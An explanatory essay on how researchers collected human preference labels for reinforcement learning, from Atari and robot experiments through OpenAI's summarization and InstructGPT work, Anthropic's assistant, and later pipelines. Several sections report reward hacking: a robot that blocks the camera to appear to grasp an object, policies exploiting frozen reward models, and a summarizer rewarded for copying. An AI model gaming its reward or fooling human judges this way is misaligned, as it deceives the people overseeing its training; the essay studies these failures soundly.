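Enduro is a driving game in which the player scores by passing other cars. A policy that steers at random almost never passes one, so it gets almost nothing to learn from in the score. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm. But it did only about as well as DQN, a different algorithm trained on the score, so the comparisons made up for a weakness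 in one algorithm rather than being a better guide than the score.

In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, whereas one trained on synthetic labels eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the game's score. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of Qbert might be too confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues also list Breakout as a game where the method failed.

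### Teaching a backflip

The three new behaviours fit the method's purpose best, since a task that already has a score doesn't need human comparisons. An author taught the Hopper robot to do backflips by making about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. In that time, the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the result looked much less elegant than the backflip learned from comparisons.

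In the other two experiments, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg, and the car in Enduro learned to stay level with the cars around it instead of passing them, though changes in the game's background still disrupted this behavior. The people who had trained the policies judged all of these results from videos, with no true score for comparison.

People who judge behavior by eye can be fooled, as OpenAI reported at the time. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Once someone had noticed the problem, the researchers fixed it in this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

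### Why people had to keep answering

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which were necessary. In one version, they collected all the labels in a single batch at the beginning. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

The reward model was trained only on the clumsy play of an untrained policy. It could learn that missing the ball is bad, but little about how a good player wins a point. As the policy improved, it reached situations without labels, where the reward model had to extrapolate. This is dangerous in reinforcement learning because a policy trained to find high scores will also find situations where the score is too high by mistake. If people are still comparing clips, they will soon see the odd behaviour and reject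 it.

This experiment used synthetic labels, so it did not test how well people notice such errors. It shows that even perfect answers are not enough if they are all about early behaviour. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training, so the contractors needed a timetable.

### More answers, less time for each

Researchers went from collecting a few answers to thousands without asking people to work for weeks, because each comparison took less time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than 10 times the human time, so each comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long. A whole attempt in APRIL could last 1,000 steps, whereas a robot clip lasted between 15 and 60.

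The figures are rough. APRIL's tests used a rule in place of the expert, so their human time can only be estimated. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Akrour's had at most four moving parts to control, while some of the simulated robots had dozens. But the explanation is sound, because most of a long attempt adds little to the single choice made at the end.

The contractors saw only a tiny part of what the policy did. Each Atari comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or about half of one percent. Christiano and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives about 0.1% for the experiments in general. A later version gives less than 1%, which fits the Atari figures better. Computing for an Atari run already cost about as much as labelling, so there was less to gain from reducing the number of comparisons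 further.

### Where people and the score disagree

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used nine Atari games to look more closely at why human labels sometimes did worse. Before collecting comparisons, they trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. These demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Most runs used synthetic labels, but in some, contractors without experience in reinforcement learning provided up to 6,800 comparisons per game.

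The contractors also didn't have to keep pace with the policy minute by minute. They labelled new clips about every six hours, while the policy continued to train on the current reward model. This was still live collection, because they judged the policy's recent behaviour.

Beamrider was the only game in which the policy did better with human labels than with synthetic ones. In most games it did about equally well with either, and in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge it did clearly worse with human labels. The policy no longer failed at Qbert. The reward model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but it matched the score well over longer stretches of play.

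A policy trained on human comparisons may score poorly because the people made mistakes or because they wanted something other than a high score, and Ibarz and colleagues found both. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. Adding similar numbers of errors to synthetic labels made little difference to performance in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time between rewards.

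The contractor's goals also differed from the games' scores. In Pong and Breakout, the contractor gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring points, and the policy learned to drop the ball sometimes because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. These preferences are sensible for teaching a beginner, but a reward model turns a hint about how to improve into part of the goal, so the policy learns to follow the hint even when it doesn't improve play. Favouring progress in this way had helped in Enduro in 2017, because progress towards passing a car does lead to passing it.

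Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when people stop answering after a successful run. They froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. This is stronger evidence for live collection than the Pong rallies, because these reward models had received labels throughout a full run. A new policy could still find errors in the reward model that the old policy had never exploited. They saw reward hacking persist only when the reward model was frozen, so for these games an update every few hours was frequent enough.

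### Larger crowds

One contractor's judgments in one run are weak evidence about people in general. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run using judgments by 2,033 people from 46 countries. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers repeated the training ten times for each task.

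After the first round of questions, when the robot was still flailing, the policies trained on human labels did better in all three tasks. In walking, they reached 87% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, against 69% with synthetic labels. Yet the human and synthetic labels had matched on only 75% of the pairs for walking and 58% for running. The crowd often called a pair a tie, whereas the program that produced the synthetic labels always picked a winner, even when both clips showed the robot flailing. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's willingness to call ties helped.

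After the tenth and last round, policies trained with synthetic labels overtook those trained with human labels. From then until the end of training, policies with human labels averaged 61% of the reference performance in standing, compared with 96% for those with synthetic labels. The gaps in walking and running were smaller. In an example of the "walking" that people had taught, the robot was running, with both feet off the ground.

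The researchers conclude that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the goal. That is plausible, but the gap opened during 310,000 steps without further human feedback. It may partly reflect how well each of the two reward models worked once frozen, and more rounds of feedback might have narrowed it.

Other comparisons have found smaller differences. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 crowd workers to label clips from existing recordings, then trained policies on the same recordings. Using their steadiest learning algorithm, they got almost the same average result on the standard walking and running robots from crowd labels as from synthetic ones. Crowd labels gave higher scores in all five Atari games tested, but the gap was larger than the variation between runs only in Breakout and Qbert. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for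 Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven sets of robot recordings was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones, and most of the difference came from one walking robot. All of these policies learned from fixed recordings, so the experiments provide little evidence about policies that keep producing new behaviour.

Synthetic labels can be worse than human ones when the goal is a robot that people like to watch. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true score displayed above each one. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower score, because the robot in the other clip moved in a clumsy or roundabout way.

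The number of matching labels can therefore be misleading. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. At each step, a program generated 256 variations on what a competent policy would do and combined them, giving more weight to plans the reward model scored highly. One of the authors had labelled 300 pairs of clips without seeing the true scores. When that person chose a winner, the choice agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the extra weight on high-scoring plans was small, but in none of the 20 runs when it was large.

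The trouble seems to have come from the 55 pairs whose two members the person could not tell apart. With all 300 pairs in their true order, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs even under the stronger search. Leaving out 55 pairs at random did no harm, but when those 55 were left out, the arm never opened the drawer. The program was choosing among plans that differed only slightly, and the labels contained almost no information about such differences.

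Asking about the plans the program itself produced helped. In a version with 500 synthetic labels, Bakshi and Bose used half of them on the arm's behaviour under an earlier version of the reward model. Under strong search, the arm then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when all the labels came from older recordings.

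## Why did language-model researchers stop collecting labels during training?

The Atari experiments had shown that a policy could go wrong once people stopped judging its latest behaviour. When researchers at OpenAI began training language models from human comparisons in 2019, they therefore kept raters working throughout most training runs. By 2020 they had switched to collecting labels in large batches between training runs, and they spent far more time with the raters. Live collection was awkward to program and debug, but the main problem was label quality. Labels that had to arrive during a training run were hard to check, and the researchers noticed too late what their raters were rewarding.

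### Choosing the best of four texts

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web pages. In two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a style that was either cheerful or vividly descriptive. In two others, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from the discussion site Reddit. The Reddit posts came with their writers' own summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

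The raters were freelancers working through Scale AI, a company that sells labelling. They read a passage and chose the best of four texts that the model had written for it. Offering four texts instead of two makes better use of the time a rater spends reading a long post. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four options:

$$P(\text{text } b \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

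If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts that a rater will choose the top text 53% of the time.

The policy then trained on these scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2. Write π for the probability that the policy gives to a text and ρ for the probability that the original model gives to it. The reward is

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, as it was for news articles, and training has made a certain text a thousand times more likely than before. The logarithm is about 6.9, so the text loses about 0.7 points. The researchers had scaled the scores so that texts from the original model typically differed from the average by about one point, which makes this a substantial deduction. The penalty keeps the writing fluent, since raters of style were not asked to judge whether a passage made sense.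 It also keeps the policy near the kind of text that raters have already judged, where the reward model is more reliable.

For live collection, the researchers decided in advance how many labels they needed at each point in training. After a fraction t of the training, they needed a share 1 − (1 − t)² of the labels to be collected during the run, which meant three quarters by the halfway point. If the raters fell behind, training paused, which it had not done in the Atari experiments of 2017. To avoid pauses, the software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for raters. The software retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time on all the labels collected so far.

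For the style tasks, the researchers collected 5,000 comparisons before training the policy. Raters then preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Neither using 20,000 comparisons nor collecting them during training clearly improved these results. For summaries, the researchers used up to 60,000 labels, and how they arranged the work with raters began to matter.

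### Hidden test questions

Scale AI handled the quality control. It first taught the task to a few raters it trusted, using the researchers' instructions and examples they had labelled. These raters judged many texts from the original model, and Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed as test questions. It then mixed these, unmarked, into the work of the larger group of freelancers. Software tracked each freelancer's estimated reliability and adjusted how often they got a test question. Those who did badly could no longer take part.

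Test questions are a sensible way to check piecework, but they worked poorly when labels were collected during training. A freelancer has to answer several of them before anyone can tell carelessness from bad luck. Meanwhile, the freelancer's other answers were going to the reward model, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, the policy might have trained on that rater's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

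The test questions also became easier to recognise. All of them used texts from the original model, so they looked just like the real questions at the start of a run but less and less like them as the policy changed. Scale kept only questions on which trusted raters agreed, so the tests were probably a poor measure of how carefully someone handled close calls. Close calls were common, since the four texts usually came from the same policy. Even the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four only about 60% of the time, so a wrong answer was weak evidence against a rater.

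An earlier version of the task asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10, and those scores were even harder to check. When most texts deserve a 7 or an 8, a rater who gives those scores without reading can look competent.

### A summarizer that copied

Ziegler and colleagues had three raters compare the trained model's summary with the human-written one for each of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles. At least two of the three preferred the model's summary for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

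This worried the researchers because the model was barely summarizing. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The model did show some skill in choosing what to copy. 78% of its summaries of news articles opened with the article's first three words, but only about 1% did when the article began with a label such as "Fully charged:". But the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned this from the raters.

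Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that raters followed their instructions, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied sometimes, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19 respectively, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names.

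That does not explain why raters would prefer copied sentences to a summary written by a person, which should also be accurate. The other explanation is that some raters were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is faster than checking whether a paraphrase is fair, so a rater who mainly looks for copying can answer more questions. The researchers blamed themselves for not noticing and penalising this, and said that collecting labels during training had made it harder to do so.

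The human-written summaries were also worse than one might expect, at least for news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) examined 143 judgments in which their own, more carefully trained raters had compared a news article's first three sentences with its official summary. The rater strongly favoured the opening sentences in 20 of these judgments. In 13 of those cases the official summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The official summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

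Part of the 84% on news is therefore probably due to weak competing summaries. The 96% on Reddit is harder to explain that way. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues' raters judged simple copying to be a poor way of summarizing Reddit posts. The two sets of posts differed, because the 2020 researchers removed the shortest human summaries, which were usually bad. But the reversal is large, and it fits the suspicion that many of the 2019 raters were checking for copying.

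### The case for batches

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for abandoning fully live collection. The software was complicated, because gathering labels, training the reward model and training the policy all depended on one another, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. It was also hard to debug. To diagnose problems with the reward model, the researchers often had to stop live collection, test it alone, and then start again. Finally, Scale had to do considerable work to make its quality checks fast enough, and quality still slipped during long runs.

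One accident shows how little raters could do during training. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever raters liked least. Raters were following instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The same bug also reversed the penalty for drifting from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training was over. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the line.

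Their alternative was to work in rounds. Raters would label a batch of texts from the original model, and the researchers would train a reward model on those labels and freeze it while the policy trained. They would then have raters label a batch from the new policy and repeat the process. Because training would not depend on immediate answers, the researchers would have time to check them. Jiwei Li and colleagues had come to a similar view in 2016, after finding that batches worked about as well as live collection in simulated dialogues.

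In the 2019 summarization experiments, live label collection did better than a single early batch. When each policy was trained on 60,000 labels, raters preferred the one trained with live labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The researchers noticed that the batch-trained model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. On ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, live collection was about three points ahead on news but barely ahead on Reddit.

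This is fairly weak evidence. Training runs vary a good deal, and paying people to label several runs of each kind was too expensive, so the researchers warned that the ROUGE gap might be mostly noise. The preference figures come from the same pool of raters whose judgment was in doubt. If those raters rewarded copying, they could prefer a policy that had learned more from them because it copied more. The comparison was also with a single batch of labels, whereas the researchers proposed repeated batches, which would let raters judge later behaviour too.

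Researchers also had reason to expect batches to work better for language models than for Atari. Unlike an untrained Atari policy, a language model can already write, and the penalty discourages it from moving far from the texts that raters have seen. Stiennon and colleagues showed the limits of this protection by training policies against a frozen reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less even though the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people disliked.

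### Training a team of raters

Stiennon and colleagues switched entirely to collecting labels in batches and changed how they worked with raters. They first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few people to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger team.

The researchers recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Raters earned an hourly wage, so nobody was paid more for rushing. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who reached a minimum speed and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

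In the main task, a rater read the summaries before the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. One Reddit user had summarized his own post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone reading only this would probably think that he had just left a long relationship and was dating again. According to the post, he had had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a date. A rater who read the post first would know what he meant and might miss the ambiguity. Reading the summaries first also made it harder to judge a summary by looking for its sentences in the post. After writing these interpretations, the rater read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

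Most comparisons went to one rater, because the researchers wanted as many labels as possible. But 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool that others also answered. The researchers used these to see who often disagreed with the rest, and showed raters the disputed cases so that they could improve. The researchers sometimes answered comparisons themselves to measure how closely each rater's answers matched theirs. Raters could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, come to office hours, or talk through disagreements on a video call. The researchers kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed those who performed worst.

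The researchers were hiring and training their own raters, so they built a website for them instead of using a crowdsourcing site such as Mechanical Turk. They could assign different comparisons to different raters, and raters could explain a choice or object to a question. In 2019, freelancers answering questions for Scale had dealt with the researchers only through the company.

The effort worked by the researchers' main measure, since raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another on a set of comparisons both groups had judged. Afterwards, excluding the raters who agreed with researchers least did not improve the reward model, and discarding low-confidence answers made it worse. Perhaps training and dismissing raters had already eliminated the worst labels, leaving ones that were imperfect but still informative.

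The batches were less systematic than the 2019 plan. The researchers trained four generations of reward models, on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each time using everything collected so far. They had no set method for choosing which summaries to send out and picked what seemed best at the time. By their published counts, fewer than a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The others used summaries written by humans, summaries from models that imitated them, and summaries that an earlier reward model had scored highest among several attempts by such a model.

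Raters' standards may shift during a long project as they gain experience or as new people join. To check for this, the researchers had raters compare summaries from the imitating model with human-written ones in most batches. The model's share of wins stayed about the same throughout.

The new policies wrote real summaries. Raters preferred those of the smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The improvement over 2019 can't be credited to batch collection alone, because the models were also larger, the raters were better prepared, and the policy started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. That starting point matters in itself. When Ziegler and colleagues used it with live labels, their policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the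 time on Reddit and 30% on news.

### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed people who could judge far more than summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used requests that customers had typed into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Customers asked for stories, advertisements, ideas and answers to factual questions, and some requests were offensive or dangerous.

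The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates marked which requests and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same request, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive requests that called for tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
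- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The last part was a substitute for hiring people by demographic group, which the researchers could not legally do. They aimed for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but these were not strict limits, and they used their judgment in the final choice. They kept the team small so they could talk to everyone. As in 2020, they trained the contractors and answered questions in a chat room.

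The contractors also did more kinds of work than earlier raters. They wrote some of the first requests, because few customers were giving the models plain instructions yet. They wrote example answers for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to imitate before any reinforcement learning. Then they compared answers that the models produced.

The researchers had contractors rank four to nine answers at once to get more comparisons from each request. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. This saves a lot of reading, but 36 pairs from one ranking are less informative than 36 separate judgments, because a contractor who misreads one of nine answers may get up to eight pairs wrong.

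The overlap also caused a problem in training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data, and it began to fit those particular answers instead of learning what made an answer good. The researchers solved this by using all the pairs from one request in the same training step, which also took less compute because the model had to score each answer only once. They collected rankings for about 33,000 training requests, usually from one contractor per request.

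Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between answers from models that had only imitated the contractors' examples, and a minority came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers could in principle keep repeating the cycle of labelling and training, but in practice InstructGPT was further from collecting labels during training than the summarization project's original plan of repeated rounds.

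InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the 40 contractors who supplied its labels. To test this, the researchers hired a separate group of raters who produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did. The researchers also divided the training contractors into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the group left out.

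Both results suggest that the model learned something more general than individual quirks. The held-out raters had not taken the screening test, which makes their judgments more informative. But they came from the same suppliers, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would never take this kind of work.

### Who the raters were

The summarization and InstructGPT teams both filled in voluntary, anonymous surveys, as did the workers Anthropic hired to train its own assistant in 2022.

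| Raters | Replies | Women | Nationality | Largest ethnic groups | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2020 | 21 | 62% | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% White, 24% Southeast Asian | 85% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 44% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White | 89% |
| Anthropic, general workers, 2022 | 115 | 52% | Not reported | 82% White | 64% |
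| Anthropic, selected workers, 2022 | 28 | 46% | Not reported | 68% White | 71% |

Each respondent in the OpenAI surveys accounts for about five percentage points, and more than half of the InstructGPT contractors may not have replied. Even so, the teams clearly differed. Nearly three quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, compared with a quarter of Anthropic's general workers.

Stiennon and colleagues thought that for a task like summarizing, researchers could reasonably decide what counts as good. They wrote that where people disagree about how a model should behave, the people it affects should help define good behavior and should be among the raters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors did not represent the people who would use the model. They described InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of these contractors, who followed the researchers'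 instructions when working on requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors could not see why a customer had made a request, so they had to guess what would help.

### Weekly updates with crowdworkers

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, took nearly the opposite approach to staffing. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited workers in the United States with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification to chat with a model about anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. An average conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of the two.

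The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, rather than training them to match the researchers' own judgments. They hoped that a large and varied set of labels would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked one. When they noticed that about 20 workers were producing some 80% of the data, they reviewed those workers' conversations, assuming that someone who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge replies well. They put the best workers on a list that grew to about 30 people, roughly half of them hired through Upwork, and talked with them daily on Slack.

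Anthropic's researchers had tried more conventional checks. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. The models also kept changing, so scores from different weeks weren't comparable. The drawback of the looser approach was that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers less often than OpenAI's raters agreed with theirs.

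Once the researchers had policies trained by reinforcement learning, they replaced the models workers were talking to with new ones about once a week, for around five weeks. Each week they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy from them. They called this "online" training, but it was not live collection in the 2019 sense, because no policy's training paused for new labels. They offered workers several versions at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's replies more alike, and a mixture keeps the comparisons varied.

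The researchers also tested whether fresh comparisons helped because they were better or only because they added more data. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of replies by the initial model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among replies by the initial model, by a model that wrote several replies and kept the one with the highest score, and by the weekly versions. All other settings were the same. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

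This is better evidence for fresh labels than the 2019 comparison, because the amount of data was equal and the labels came in rounds. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly schedule, since another third of the mixture also came from an improved model. The researchers also caution that the workers may have become better at the task during the project. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit of live collection comes from judging what recent models do, and that waiting a week does not eliminate that benefit.

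### Recent pipelines

Meta now uses a similar cycle for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025. After releasing a version, they collect conversations with it from the public and from people working for Meta. They filter these for privacy and safety and select a varied sample for trained raters to label. They use the labels to update the reward models, which help train the next version.

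Some raters read a finished conversation and judge the final reply. Others chat with the character and judge each reply as it comes, as Anthropic's workers did. Raters choose the more engaging of two replies, answer questions about common faults, such as refusing a harmless request, and sometimes rewrite a bad reply. In a separate task, they gently challenge a character to see whether it stays in its role. The researchers discard pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to reward those instead of quality.

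Meta also has a record of how millions of users react, which OpenAI's researchers lacked in 2019. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after filtering, and kept paid raters' comparisons as the main source of reward. They ended up using only two of the user signals they tried (whether the person continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs up), and only to help select training examples.

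Other projects collect a large set once and publish it for anyone to use. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered about 40,000 comparisons of answers from 17 models for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part through the companies Scale AI and Translated. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. Three to five people judged each pair independently and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

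This checks the labels much more closely than collecting one per comparison does, and it is possible because no policy is being trained in the meantime. It also relies on suppliers to manage a workforce far too large to supervise in a chat room. The supplier may affect the labels. Scale's raters often called one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the raters were trained differently, though Translated's raters also worked on other languages and possibly easier requests.

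Projects now also have to decide whether raters may ask an AI for help. Wang and colleagues allowed internet searches but banned language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models built from labels by people and AI, allowed its raters to consult leading language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. For pairs with an objectively better answer, the researchers ran the AI check in advance, so raters usually had the result when they read the answers.

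## What were the raters told to do?

Every research team told raters, at least briefly, what "better" meant, rather than simply asking which behaviour they liked. Most teams explained more as they moved from robots to summaries and then to requests of every kind. A reward model learns from the raters' choices, so these explanations became part of the policy's goal.

### Rules for robots and games

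Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and listed what counted as better for each robot and game. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the first priority was for its center to move to the right. Moving left was worse than staying still. If two clips were roughly tied, contractors were to pick the one in which its center was higher.

These instructions are a reward function partly written in words. A formula would also need a number for how much height is worth compared with forward movement. The contractors needed only an order of priority and a sense of what counted as "roughly tied", and the reward model learned the numbers from their answers.

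Some rules also covered how to weigh good and bad moments within a clip. Reacher is a robot arm that has to bring a green dot close to a red one. Contractors were told to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance for the whole clip over one that was near for a while and far for a while. Suppose one arm stays 1 unit away and another spends half the clip at 0 and half at 2. The average distance is 1 for both, so they tie if the reward falls in proportion to distance. If the reward falls with the square of the distance, the average rewards are −1 and −2, and the steady arm wins. The rule therefore settled how steeply to punish distance, which a designer normally decides when writing a reward formula.

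Ant's contractors likewise applied a judgment that the researchers had already made. They preferred the robot that was standing upright or, failing that, the one whose middle was higher. This explains much of Ant's success with human labels.

For Atari, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. The researchers then gave them a line or two about each game. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was "good" and getting shot was "very bad". Contractors were to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the player had got there, even if one player had more lives left. This suits the reward model because it scores a clip by adding up the rewards for each moment. If contractors had given credit for earlier success, the model would have learned to reward whatever was on the screen during the clip. If the player was already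 dead when the clip began, contractors were to treat it as average play.

The written rule for Enduro was only to pass cars and not be passed, so contractors added their own criterion when they gave credit for getting closer. For the other Enduro behaviour, staying level with traffic, the clips were of the same kind, but a one-line change in the guide made passing a fault.

### A few bullet points and some examples

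In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues described each language task in a few bullet points. A good summary was useful "in general", stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that was not in the source or, for news articles, quotations that did not appear word for word in the article.

The researchers also gave Scale AI, the company that managed the raters, about 50 to 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. They acknowledged that the written instructions for the style tasks "do not completely define the task", because raters also learned from these examples. This may explain why the published bullet points don't mention redundancy, even though the researchers wrote that they had told raters to penalize it as well as inaccuracy.

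The listed faults all concerned material that was missing from the source. Copied sentences can't have such faults, which helps explain why the summarizer learned to copy. The list also had no order of priority, so raters had no written rule for choosing between an accurate summary that missed the main point and a complete one that got a detail wrong. Ziegler and colleagues found such choices hard themselves, and suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is most serious can probably still agree that both problems are real.

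In the style tasks, an instruction could overrule the quality raters were supposed to judge. Raters were told to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a story, but to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The researchers wanted text that was both happy and inoffensive, so they made inoffensiveness part of the definition of happy. This was the rule that had embarrassing results when a bug reversed the reward.

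### Ranked criteria

Stiennon and colleagues said openly that their raters should apply the researchers' own standard. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the original post to somebody who could read only the summary.

For raters, they divided this into six qualities, with the more important ones generally first:

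1. Essence: does the summary represent the post well?
2. Clarity: is it easy to read?
3. Accuracy: does it contain the same information?
4. Purpose: does it do the same job as the post, such as asking for advice?
5. Concision: is it short and to the point?
6. Style: does it read like the original?

Raters also got a glossary of Reddit slang, a worked comparison and examples of how to write down what a summary seemed to mean. But they couldn't tell from a ranking how much added clarity would justify a small inaccuracy. The researchers told them that there were no "hard and fast rules" for this and that they would learn "through practice and feedback". The feedback included the researchers' own choices and reasons, so raters were learning the researchers' trade-offs from examples.

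Raters sometimes scored summaries from 1 to 7 instead of comparing them, and the instructions for scoring were more exact. A summary that included anything not in the post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy, and one substantial made-up detail meant a 4. For news, the researchers told raters to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences ran, so that they would not mark down the official summaries for having originally been bullet points. This made the comparison with official summaries fairer, but scores for news and for Reddit therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

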